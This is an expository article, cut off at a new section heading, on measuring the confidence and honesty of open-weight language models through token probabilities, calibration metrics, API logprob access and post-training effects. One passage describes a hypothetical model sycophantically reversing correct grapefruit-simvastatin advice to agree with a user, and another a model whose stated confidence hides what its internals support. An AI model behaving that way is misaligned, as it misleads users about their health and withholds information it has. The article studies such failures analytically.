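# White-box methods for confidence and honesty in open-weight models

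## What weight access provides, and how confidence and honesty are measured

People now consult large language models, which are programs that continue text, about medicines, contracts, investments and code. These models are more useful when people can tell which answers to trust. White-box methods for confidence and honesty look for that information in the numbers a model computes while it answers, as well as in its output text. They need access to the model's weights, the billions of parameters learned in training that determine every later computation.

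An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Examples include Qwen3 from Alibaba, Llama 3.2 from Meta and DeepSeek-V3 from DeepSeek. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access to the models through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send prompts and receive replies. The leading closed models are generally stronger than the open ones. One argument for open weights is that a smaller model whose internal computation is visible might provide more reliable warnings of its own mistakes than a stronger model that returns only text. Judging that argument requires knowing where in the computation each kind of confidence score comes from, who can access it, and what would make one score better than another.

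### From text to token probabilities

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model with about three billion parameters, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. The model converts each token to a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of 28 layers. Each layer updates the vector at each position using the vectors at that position and earlier ones, so the vector for "bank" is different after "river" than after "savings". The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state, or activation, which probes take as input and steering modifies. In Llama 3.2 3B, a hidden state has 3,072 numbers, which makes about 86,000 numbers per token across the 28 layers.

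After the last layer the model multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix that produces one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function named softmax turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

The number $\tau$ is the temperature, normally 1. With only three tokens, whose logits were 5, 3 and 1, the probabilities would be about 87%, 12% and 2%. Raising the temperature to 2 would flatten them to about 67%, 24% and 9%. Temperature therefore changes the measured confidence without changing how the tokens rank.

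Software usually reports the natural logarithm of a token's probability, its logprob. DeepInfra's *Log Probabilities*, the documentation of a company that hosts open-weight models, gives an example in which a model continues the words "I have this dream" with a comma (logprob −2.66), "where" (−0.40), "every" (−3.16) and "time" (−0.14). Those convert to probabilities of about 7%, 67%, 4% and 87%. (A second example in the same documentation can only be illustrative. It puts "Hello" at −0.0023 and "Hi" at −1.42 in the same position, which is 99.8% and 24%, and the probabilities at one position cannot add up to more than 1.)

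The model then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for measuring uncertainty in language models, describes this in two steps. The input $x$ and the weights $\theta$ yield the sequence of token distributions, $T = P_{\mathcal{V}}(x, \theta)$, and a decoding procedure turns the distributions into an answer, $y = f_{\text{decoding}}(T)$. Randomness enters in the second step, because the same weights and preceding text always give the same next distribution, apart from small numerical differences between machines.

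Token probabilities show in one run how likely a model is to give a particular short answer, which someone who sees only text must estimate by asking the same question many times. Suppose a model must answer yes or no and gives "yes" a probability of 70%. Estimating that figure by counting answers has a standard error of about 14 percentage points after ten runs and about 5 after a hundred. The advantage of token probabilities shrinks for longer answers, because a model can word the same claim in many ways and the probability is spread over all of them.

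### Three levels of access

With black-box access, the user sees only the model's text but can still measure confidence in two ways. The user can ask the model for a number, such as "90% sure", which papers call verbalized confidence, or ask the same question repeatedly and measure how much the answers agree. The model generates a stated confidence token by token, like the rest of its answer, and nothing in the mechanism ties that number to how often the model is right. In the OpenAI forum thread *Truncated probability value returned by GPT4.1*, a developer asked whether a probability written by GPT-4.1 was any use for classification, and someone warned that models have "favorite numbers". Ou and colleagues add that prompting a model to judge its own uncertainty mixes uncertainty about the answer with variation caused by the prompt's wording.

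Grey-box access adds the token probabilities, which a user can multiply to get the likelihood of a whole answer. White-box access means having the weights and running them, so the user can read any hidden state and change it while the model is answering.

| Access | What the user has | Methods it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The text of the answer | Stated confidence; agreement among samples |
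| Grey-box | Text and token probabilities | Sequence likelihood; semantic entropy weighted by likelihood |
| White-box | All internal numbers, to read and to change | Truth probes; correctness probes; steering |

Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. One version weights each answer by its probability, which requires grey-box access. A simpler version counts answers and needs only their text, so black-box access is enough.

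Much of the literature confusingly uses only two levels of access. In the survey by Ou and colleagues, "white-box" covers both methods that only read token probabilities (such as the highest token probability or the average entropy of the token distributions) and methods that alter or retrain the weights. Many of these methods would run on any service that returns logprobs, though a reader could conclude from the label that they all need a downloaded model.

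More access to a model does not by itself give better confidence estimates. Ou and colleagues compared 21 methods on five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families, using trivia questions (TriviaQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming problems (HumanEval). Deg and EigV performed best overall. Both sample several answers, measure how similar each is to the others and derive a score from the resulting network of similarities, so they need only the model's text output. The ranking of methods changed with the task and with whether the model reasoned before answering, so the lead of Deg and EigV is an average over these three tasks, not a general rule. Still, a method that requires access to a model's internals has to beat agreement among samples, which any customer of a closed API can compute by paying for a few extra answers.

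Downloadable weights also do not guarantee white-box access in practice. Large open models need expensive hardware, so many people use them through a hosting company's API, which does not give them direct access to the weights. DeepInfra's API returns the logprob of each generated token and up to 20 alternatives per position. These tokens are a small part of a vocabulary of 100,000 or more, but they usually hold nearly all the probability. The API does not return hidden states. A customer who uses DeepSeek-V3 this way has grey-box access to an open-weight model and can compute sequence likelihood but cannot use a probe. To train probes or steer the model, the customer must run the weights on hardware they control or find a host that exposes the internals. This cost pushes users of white-box methods toward smaller models.

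### What the closed APIs return

People often say that closed APIs never give token probabilities. That is wrong, although it comes close to the truth for the strongest models.

OpenAI ties access to log probabilities (logprobs) to reasoning, the private working that its recent models can write before they answer. A setting named reasoning effort controls how much they write. For the GPT-6 family, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove all requests for logprobs unless reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept "none", which implies that they can return logprobs with reasoning off. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not accept it. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), in its 3 September entry for the release of GPT-6 Astra, lists logprobs and custom temperature values among the features the model does not support. *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a page in the software directory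 TrustList, reports that the API also rejects "none" for GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November. If OpenAI has kept its GPT-6 rule, that model does not return logprobs either.

The loss of the temperature setting also affects black-box methods. A user of GPT-6 Astra can still sample repeated answers and compare them, but cannot control how much they vary.

Access to logprobs varied across the GPT-5 series. According to a user in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, OpenAI's reasoning models had lacked logprobs since the first one, o1-preview. The developer who opened that thread had used logprobs to judge how far to trust answers drawn from retrieved documents, and had to remove that feature when moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini. Logprobs then came back for some later models. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2,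 GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.4, and all four returned the logprob of the generated token. Requests for two or more alternatives at each position worked on GPT-5.1 but produced server errors on the other three. A later post reported that requests for 20 alternatives had begun to work on GPT-5.4 but still failed on GPT-5.4 mini. The code that users posted had reasoning switched off. The errors were generic server errors, which look more like faults than policy.

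Google went in the opposite direction. In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced logprobs for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service, covering the chosen token and its top alternatives. Later, in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reported that logprobs requests to preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro had worked until that day but now failed with the message that the model did not support logprobs. Another developer, J_Kvt, found in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them, and asked whether the change was a bug. A reply on Google's forum said that the system was working as intended and that 3.X models no longer return logprobs. The thread does not give the replier's role, so the reply is weaker evidence than official documentation. Another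 user report, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, describes Google's newer API as lacking the logprobs fields altogether. The forum reply covers only the 3.X generation, so anyone planning to use logprobs with Gemini 4 would need to send a test request first. Anthropic's API for Claude has historically had no option for token probabilities.

OpenAI also sells another kind of probability through the Decisions API, which it released in October 2026. The API runs on GPT-6 Luna and answers questions with a limited set of outcomes. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) presents it as a fast way to make small choices inside a larger program, such as how to classify an input or where to send a request. A news summary of the launch, *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), describes three answer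 types: a choice among options, a score against a rubric, and a "predicate", which estimates the probability that a condition is true. In *Release* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison used a predicate to ask whether a photograph of two pelicans contained any mammals, and the API returned a probability of 0.0. In exact arithmetic a softmax never gives zero, so the service either rounds the figure or computes it another way.

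That probability applies to a condition the developer has written, not to a token in the model's own answer, as a logprob does. A developer could still get a probability that a model's answer is correct by submitting an answer from a stronger model and asking whether it is right. Box, a document-storage company that adopted the service early, does something similar when it sends lower-confidence cases to human reviewers. Its published test on 30 insurance certificates reported speed and accuracy, but not whether conditions rated at 80% are true 80% of the time. A user would have to check that on cases with known answers.

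The closed models that people would most want to consult on a hard question return only text, or little more. OpenAI's cheaper models offer grey-box access, but only with reasoning off, so users can measure confidence only in a weaker mode than they would choose for difficult advice. A provider can also withdraw this access suddenly, as Gemini users found, whereas someone who has downloaded a model's weights keeps the access they started with.

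In research on model internals, steering means changing hidden states during generation, usually by adding a vector to them. OpenAI's GPT-6 guide uses "mid-turn steering" to mean sending the model extra instructions while it works. Such instructions do not change hidden states directly.

### Measuring confidence: one hundred answers

The two simplest measures of a model's confidence are calibration and discrimination. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are right. It discriminates well if right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, which depends only on the order of the scores and not on their scale.

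Four hypothetical models answer the same 100 questions, and each gets 70 right. Model A's stated confidence is 90% for every answer, and Model B's is 70%. Model C's is 95% for 60 answers, of which 57 are right, and 32.5% for the other 40, of which 13 are right. Model D splits the answers into the same two groups as Model C, but its stated confidence is 99% for the first group and 90% for the second.

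| Model | Confidence given | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on all 100 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| B | 70% on all 100 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| C | 95% on 60, 32.5% on 40 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.116 |
| D | 99% on 60, 90% on 40 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.25 |

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures calibration. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers in each bin:

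$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Model A has a single bin with confidence 0.90 and accuracy 0.70, so its ECE is 0.20. Model B's gap is zero. Both of Model C's gaps are also zero, since 57 out of 60 is 95% and 13 out of 40 is 32.5%.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. For Models A and B every comparison is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. Model C has 70 × 30 = 2,100 right-wrong pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 57 × 27 = 1,539 of them, the wrong answer has the higher score in 13 × 3 = 39, and the remaining 522 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of (1,539 + 261) / 2,100, or about 0.86.

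The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Model A scores 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. The score responds to both properties at once, and a little algebra separates them. For a group of answers with accuracy $p$ and stated confidence $q$,

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The first term on the right penalizes miscalibration and is zero when $q = p$, so a model cannot improve its expected score by stating anything other than the true frequency. The second term remains even when calibration is perfect, and it shrinks as the group's accuracy approaches 0 or 1. For Model B, the second term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Model C separates its answers into a group that is nearly always right and a group that is mostly wrong, so its average second term is lower, at 0.6 × 0.0475 + 0.4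 × 0.219, or about 0.116.

Model B shows that a model can have a perfect ECE even when its confidence reflects only its overall success rate and gives no information about any particular answer. Suppose a user can have a human check only 40 of the 100 answers. With Model C, the user can pick the 40 answers with the lowest confidence, and 57 of the remaining 60 will be right. With Model B, the user can only choose at random, and about 42 of the remaining 60 will be right.

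Model D has the opposite problem. Its confidence scores are badly inflated, with an ECE of 0.25, and its Brier score is as poor as Model A's. But it separates right from wrong answers as well as Model C does, and anyone with a set of questions with known answers could correct its scores by replacing 99% with 95% and 90% with 32.5%, which is called recalibration. Recalibration won't help Model B, because it gives every answer the same score.

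Recalibration needs labelled answers and does not need weights. A customer of a closed API can recalibrate a model's stated confidence as easily as a researcher can recalibrate a probe. If weight access is to give an open model a lasting advantage as an adviser, then, it has to come mostly from discrimination, from signals inside the model that sort right answers from wrong ones better than anything in the text does. (There is a practical exception. Where nobody has labelled answers of the relevant kind, a score that arrives already calibrated is worth a good deal.)

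The four models also have the same accuracy, which is rare in real comparisons. A stronger model that gets 95 of the 100 right and says 95% every time has an AUROC of 0.5, no better than Model B's, but its Brier score is 0.0475, less than half of Model C's. A user who must act on every answer would do better with the stronger model. Someone who compares a weak model and a strong one on AUROC or ECE alone can therefore choose the wrong one.

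Each of these measures has weaknesses that matter when reading published results. ECE depends on the choice of bins, because errors within a bin can cancel. Suppose a bin runs from 70% to 80%, and half its answers are given 71% confidence and are right 79% of the time, while the other half are given 79% and are right 71% of the time. The gap for the bin is zero, even though the model ranks the two groups backwards. ECE is also noisy in small samples. Model C's lower group has only 40 answers, and the standard error of its accuracy is about 7 percentage points, so even a perfectly calibrated model would show a gap of exactly zero only by luck. Calibration also depends on the questions as well as the model. If Model B still reports 70% confidence on a harder set where it gets half the answers right, its ECE rises from 0 to 0.20 even though the model hasn't changed.

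Ou and colleagues group their seven metrics into ranking, calibration and coverage. Ranking is another name for discrimination, and coverage measures whether a set of candidate answers contains the right one as often as promised. Their catalogue lists the kind of test that goes with each method, and for most methods based on agreement among samples, including semantic entropy, it lists only ranking. Many of these scores are not probabilities. An entropy of 1.3 can be compared with other entropies, but it can't be checked against how often answers are correct until someone maps it onto a percentage. A good AUROC for such a score shows that it tends to rank correct answers above incorrect ones, but the score still needs to be calibrated.

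### Accuracy, calibration and honesty

A well-calibrated model may still be wrong on any given question. A model can also be wrong without being dishonest, because honesty, for these methods, means saying what the model's own information supports, whether or not the answer is accurate.

Suppose that most of the documents a model learned from give the wrong opening year for a small railway station, 1871 instead of 1878, and nothing in its training pointed to 1878. The model answers 1871 no matter who asks or how they ask. This is a sincere error, because the answer is inaccurate but honest. If the model also states 90% confidence, and nine in ten of its answers at that confidence are right, it is well calibrated despite this error. A method that only makes a model more honest would not correct the date.

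Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to drink grapefruit juice while taking simvastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. The model correctly says to avoid the juice, because it can raise the level of the drug in the blood. A second user asks the same question but adds, "I'm fairly sure it's fine," and the model agrees. Changing an answer to agree with the user is called sycophancy. This error has a different cause from the wrong railway date, because the model's answer to the neutral question showed that it had the right information available.

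A changed answer may not be dishonest, for two reasons. First, the neutral answer may have been right by chance, so a fair test repeats the question many times with and without the user's opinion. A fall from 19 right answers in 20 to 6 in 20 would be hard to explain by chance. Second, the user's opinion is some evidence, and the model should weigh it. If the model is 95% sure of its answer, the odds that it is right are 19 to 1. If users who volunteer an opinion on such questions are right 70% of the time, the user's disagreement multiplies those odds by 0.3/0.7, which leaves about 8 to 1, or 89%. An honest model would become slightly less sure but still advise against the juice.

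Ordinary calibration tests can miss this failure completely because benchmark questions usually don't include a user's opinion. A model could have an ECE near zero on those questions and still agree with every confident user, with 95% confidence each time. The miscalibration would show only on a test set that included users' opinions.

A model's stated confidence can be calibrated and still leave out information. Suppose Models B and C from the last example are the same network. It writes B's flat 70% when asked for its confidence, but a researcher can recover C's two levels from its internal numbers. The written figure would be perfectly calibrated, yet it would give the user less information than the model's own computation supports. The case for white-box methods depends heavily on whether real models resemble this one, which is an empirical question.

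The grapefruit answer poses a similar but harder problem. The user's remark may have changed only the model's text, or it may have changed the model's internal estimate, in effect persuading it. By the definition above, only the first case is plainly dishonest, but both can produce identical words. A probe on the hidden states might distinguish them if it tracks what the model's information supports rather than just what the model is about to say.

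## Token probability as a measure of confidence

Token probabilities take less extra computation to collect than any other internal signal, because a model already computes them to write its answer. Each token has its own probability, but a user wants one number for the whole answer. Researchers combine the probabilities in several ways, which measure slightly different things.

### From tokens to a score

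Suppose a model gives a three-token answer, and the probabilities of its tokens are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Multiplying them gives the sequence probability, 0.36. For a question $x$ and an answer made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$,

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the answer tokens before $y_i$. At temperature 1, this is how often the model would write exactly those tokens after the question.

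The product shrinks with every token, so long answers score lower than short ones whether or not they are right. Three tokens at 0.9 give 0.73, and ten give 0.35. Length-normalised likelihood removes this penalty by taking the geometric mean:

$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right)^{1/n} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i\right)$$

In the example, the three logprobs (−0.105, −0.223 and −0.693) average −0.341, which converts back to a probability of about 0.71. Some studies average the probabilities themselves, which gives 0.73 here and is less affected by a single improbable token.

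Multiple-choice questions don't require combining probabilities across tokens. If the prompt lists options A to D and asks for a letter, the first token is the whole answer. Suppose the four letters get probabilities of 0.60, 0.15, 0.03 and 0.02, and other tokens get the rest. Rescaling the four to add up to 1 gives A a confidence of 75%.

The last of these scores is P(True), which Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used for open-ended questions. The model first writes an answer. It then receives the question together with that answer and a request to judge whether the answer is true, and the score is

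$$\text{P(True)} = \frac{p(\text{“True”})}{p(\text{“True”}) + p(\text{“False”})}$$

Asking the model whether its answer is true or false turns an open question into a two-way choice, but requires another pass through the model. Showing the model several of its other sampled answers first can improve the score. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) added the true-or-false question to the end of the original response, so that the model did not have to process everything again. This cut the number of extra tokens to process by 88% on average, with similar calibration error.

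### A likely text and a likely claim

Sequence probability is the probability of a particular text, but a user wants the probability that a claim is true. The two differ partly because the same claim can be worded in several ways. Suppose a model names Paris in 95% of its answers to "What is the capital of France?", with 50% worded "Paris", 25% "It's Paris" and 20% "The capital of France is Paris". No single answer has a probability above 50%. Kadavath and colleagues had the same problem with "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", so they showed the model lettered options when they tested calibration. Semantic entropy addresses the problem by grouping sampled answers by meaning.

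Length normalisation can overstate confidence because predictable tokens dilute the uncertain ones. In a ten-token sentence where the only real choice is the name of a city, the model might give that token a probability of 0.5 and each of the other nine 0.99. The product is 0.46, close to the model's 0.5 confidence in the city, but the geometric mean is 0.92. Adding more predictable tokens would raise the geometric mean further, even if the model were no more certain of the city.

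Neither score can correct an error that the model learned. If the model learned the wrong opening year for the railway station, it may give that year a very high probability, and summing over every wording would only raise it.

### Calibration before and after post-training

Pretraining teaches a network to predict the next token of existing text, which produces a base model. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on example answers and continues with methods that favour preferred or correct answers, such as reinforcement learning.

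Kadavath and colleagues tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Calibration improved with size, although replacing one option with "none of the above" made it worse. Their models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) looked miscalibrated, but changing the temperature corrected much of this on several tests. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report became the usual citation for the same pattern in a commercial model, which was well calibrated before post-training and less so afterward. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, still list it among the works that establish the effect.

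If post-training makes token probabilities unreliable, asking the model to state its confidence might work better. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell et al., 2023) found that it often did. On trivia questions, GPT-4's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.024, against 0.078 for its "label probability". The closed models mostly offered no logprobs, so the paper estimated label probability by sampling ten answers and grouping them by meaning, which measures agreement among samples. The GPT-4 result therefore doesn't show that stated confidence beats token probability, though people often cite it that way. The result was less clear for Llama-2-70B-Chat, the only open model tested. Using stated confidence lowered its ECE on trivia from 0.151 to 0.071 but raised its Brier score after recalibration from 0.156 to 0.186, which suggests that the stated numbers separated right answers from wrong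 ones less well.

A small calculation shows why post-training could have this effect. Suppose that on some class of questions answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%, and the model gives A with probability $q$. Pretraining minimises the expected log loss, $-(0.7 \ln q + 0.3 \ln(1-q))$, which is lowest at the calibrated value, $q = 0.7$. A reward of 1 for each right answer has the expected value $0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$, which is highest at $q = 1$, so training on that reward alone pushes the model toward giving A with certainty.

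*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) develops the pretraining half of this argument into a theory. If a base model were right on only 60% of the questions where it put 70% on one meaning, it could lower its loss by shifting probability away from that meaning, and pretraining should find such an easy improvement. The model can make this correction only if it can predict its own distribution of answers before it starts writing. In more than 650 evaluations, nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, while many post-trained ones were overconfident. The researchers measured confidence from 50 samples per question, so their results are only indirect evidence about token scores. Among three related Mistral 7B models, the base model and the one with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the one that also had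 direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

Evidence from 2026 indicates that post-training still damages the calibration of token probabilities. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang et al., 2026) measured confidence as the average token probability of short answers. For Olmo 2 7B, whose developers publish a checkpoint after each stage of training, expected calibration error (ECE) on trivia was 0.163 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 after reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned checkpoint was already less well calibrated than the base model, which Nakkiran's theory does not predict. Greater size only partly reduced the error in the Qwen2.5 assistants, whose ECE fell from 0.341 at 7 billion parameters to 0.209 at 72 billion.

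Tan and colleagues then fed each assistant's answers to its base model and used the base model's token probabilities as the confidence. Without labelled answers, this cut the ECE from 0.212 to 0.027 for Olmo 2 and from 0.209 to 0.044 for the largest Qwen2.5 model. Much of the gain on trivia came from correcting the overall level of the scores. For Llama 3.1 8B, rescoring lowered the Brier score from 0.209 to 0.172, while fitting a temperature to labelled answers lowered it to 0.170. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the two methods had similar ECEs, but rescoring had a Brier score of 0.147 against 0.202 for the fitted temperature, which suggests that it also ranked the answers better.

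Tan and colleagues got nearly the same calibration by training a linear map from the assistant's final hidden states to the base model's. So post-training doesn't erase all the calibration information. Recovering it this way requires the weights of both models, which customers of a closed API normally lack. The linear map's advantage over a temperature fitted to labels is largest when labels are scarce or the questions change. When Tan and colleagues tested each method on a dataset it had not been fitted on, the ECE of the label-fitted temperature rose by 0.089 on average, while that of the linear map barely changed.

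*SupportCal* (Luo, Lin et al., 2026) reports larger calibration errors on medical entrance-exam questions. Across 12 post-trained models, confidence from the option probabilities had an average ECE of 0.319, ranging from 0.206 for Qwen2.5 32B to 0.504 for Gemma 3 4B. It fits one temperature per model so that the model's probabilities resemble those of its base model, giving less weight to questions where the two choose different answers. This reduced the average ECE to 0.051, again without labels. Since rescaling alone removed most of the error, most of it came from inflated confidence.

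Reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the main way of training reasoning models, also tends to inflate token probabilities. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, describe models that become extremely confident in wrong answers, and argue mathematically that the updates that raise accuracy conflict with those that lower calibration error. They train the two goals separately and report better calibration at similar accuracy. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) instead adds a reward for agreement among a model's right answers and disagreement among its wrong ones. Developers can therefore avoid some of the miscalibration, but an ordinary downloaded assistant is still likely to have inflated token probabilities.

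### One answer, three prompts

In tests by Luo and colleagues, stated confidence was less well calibrated than token probability, with an average ECE of 0.383 against 0.319. Tian and colleagues had found the opposite. The two studies used different models, questions and measures, but *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows that such comparisons can reverse even when all three stay the same.

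Kim and Kang tested five open assistants of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 8B) on four question sets (TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and part of MMLU), which gave 20 settings of 734 to 1,155 answers each. They asked each model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct, and kept the guess, the stated probability and whether the guess was right. They then placed the same guess after different texts and computed the length-normalised likelihood of its tokens each time.

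| Text before the answer | Mean score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 0.149 | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Question, with "Answer:" opening the model's reply | 0.185 | 0.549 | 0.297 |
| The prompt that produced the answer | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.308 |
| Stated confidence, for comparison | – | 0.702 | 0.433 |

The token-probability score barely separates right answers from wrong ones when it is computed after the bare question, and stated confidence looks far better. Computing the score after the prompt that produced the answer raised its AUROC in all 20 settings, and it then separates right from wrong answers better than stated confidence does. AUROC depends only on how the answers are ranked, so the prompt must have changed their ranking and not just the level of the scores.

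The average ECE is almost the same in both contexts, but the errors are in opposite directions. Token probability was too low after the bare question in 18 of the 20 settings and too high after the original prompt in all 20. Which context looked better calibrated therefore depended on accuracy. The original prompt had the lower ECE in 8 of the 10 settings where the model got more than half the questions right, and the bare question had the lower ECE in every setting where it got fewer than half right. In 8 of the 20 settings, changing the context reversed whether token probability or stated confidence had the lower ECE, and 95% intervals supported each reversal. There were also 8 such reversals in AUROC.

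Kim and Kang edited the prompt piece by piece to find the cause. An instruction to give only a short guess raised AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722, while the request for a probability had little effect on the ranking. Response style is a plausible explanation. A model given a bare question may begin its reply with a full sentence, so a one-word answer gets a low probability even when the sentence would contain the same answer.

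The effect was at least as large in four bigger models, up to Qwen2.5 72B. It was weaker in base models, where AUROC rose in only 9 of 20 settings, although many of their answers were excluded because they didn't follow the requested format. The effect mostly disappeared when the models were given lettered options, except in Qwen3.5 9B. These results cover only short English answers without prior reasoning.

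Stated confidence was not a stable reference either. When the models rated supplied answers, they gave correct answers only 0.056 more confidence on average than plausible wrong ones. Replacing one accepted spelling of a correct answer with another could raise the rating by more than that.

"Token probability" can refer to different measurements in published comparisons. Kim and Kang found that some earlier studies scored answers under the prompt that produced them, others used a prompt that also asked for confidence, and some did not specify which prompt they used. Two papers can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model without either making an arithmetic mistake. A usable report includes the full prompt with the model's chat formatting, the method of combining token probabilities, and the rule for marking answers correct. It also needs AUROC beside ECE, because ECE changes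 with accuracy.

In practice, it is sensible to compute a confidence score under the prompt that produced the answer. The logprobs returned during generation already come from that context, so grey-box access is enough. In Kim and Kang's tests, a recalibration or cut-off fitted under one prompt did not transfer to another, so it needs refitting when the prompt changes.

### Reasoning models

When a model reasons before it answers, the probability of its answer tokens becomes almost useless as a confidence score. Ma, Schell and colleagues tested Qwen3 8B in thinking mode on GSMHard, a set of school mathematics problems with large numbers. The model got 81.0% right, and its answer-token probability had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.190. Accuracy and ECE add up to 1, which means that the probability was about 100% for practically every answer, right or wrong. They also add up to 1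 on two easier sets. The model has usually already written the number in its working before it gives the final answer, so the answer-token probability measures how reliably it copies that number.

*TERMINATOR* (2026), which looks for the point where a model could stop reasoning, uses "token confidence", the average of $-\ln p$ over the 20 most likely tokens at a position. A higher value means more confidence, because when one token takes nearly all the probability, the other 19 have tiny probabilities and therefore large values of $-\ln p$. Averaged over many reasoning traces, this measure spikes where the final answer first appears. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that in models that read images, reasoning usually raised accuracy but made scores based on answer-token likelihood worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

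Token probabilities in the reasoning hold more information than those in the final answer alone. Ma, Schell and colleagues tracked the running average token probability in Llama 3.1 8B's GSM8K solutions. It tended to rise over correct solutions and fall over incorrect ones, though the differences at any one token were small. They also compared scores on five open models and three mathematics datasets. In all 15 model-dataset pairs, the better of the two whole-response scores (arithmetic or geometric mean) had a lower ECE than either answer-token score.

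Some of those results are less impressive than they look. On GSM8K, the easier set, Qwen3 8B's whole-response average had an ECE of only 0.006, but the model got 95.8% of the problems right, and giving every answer a score of 95.8% would have produced an ECE of zero. On GSMHard, the best whole-response score had an ECE of 0.128 for Qwen3 8B and 0.597 for Llama 3.2 3B, which solved only 26% of the problems.

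With access to the weights, a researcher can also use Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the distribution over the answer tokens changes while the written reasoning stays fixed. For Qwen3 8B on GSMHard, the method gave an expected calibration error of 0.028 and took about five extra passes. Ma, Schell and colleagues tuned the dropout rate separately for each model and dataset, an advantage that a user with unfamiliar questions would not have.

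Recalibrating on labelled answers again removed much of the calibration error, and about 50 answers were often enough. But a correction fitted to one model could make another's calibration much worse. A correction fitted to a small Qwen3 model on GSM8K raised Llama 3.1 8B's ECE on the same problems by 0.458. When nearly every raw score is 100%, recalibration cannot separate wrong answers from right ones.

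Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probability Is Not Enough*, question whether the probabilities matter. They first tested a method that selects the reasoning tokens most relevant to an answer and multiplies their probabilities. Replacing all of those probabilities with the same constant generally improved calibration, even though the score then depended only on how many tokens were selected. They then based a confidence score on the number of tokens at which two models strongly disagree about what should come next. The score starts at 95% and falls by 9 points for each such token, to a minimum of 5%. Across eight models and four sets of mathematics problems, this score had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.130, compared with 0.327 to 0.424 for standard whole-response scores.

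Those figures probably do not describe the models' ordinary answers. Gemma 3 27B solved 89% of one problem set, yet its average token probability had an ECE of 0.445 on that set. At 89% accuracy, overconfidence alone could produce an ECE of at most 0.11, and average token probabilities are seldom far too low. The errors would make sense if the researchers had scored a set with about equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The count may still be a good signal, but its calibration at a model's natural accuracy remains uncertain.

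Other work looks at particular words or passages in the reasoning. *Oops, Wait* (2026) found that the probabilities of discourse words in a trace correlate strongly with the confidence the model reports, though this does not show that either signal is accurate. DeepConf discards reasoning traces whose token confidence is low over a window of text, with reported improvements on competition mathematics. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) examines DeepConf and cites earlier findings that a model's shorter traces are more often correct. A confidence score could therefore rank answers well merely by tracking length, which anyone who can see the reasoning can measure without token probabilities.

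## Semantic entropy: uncertainty about meaning

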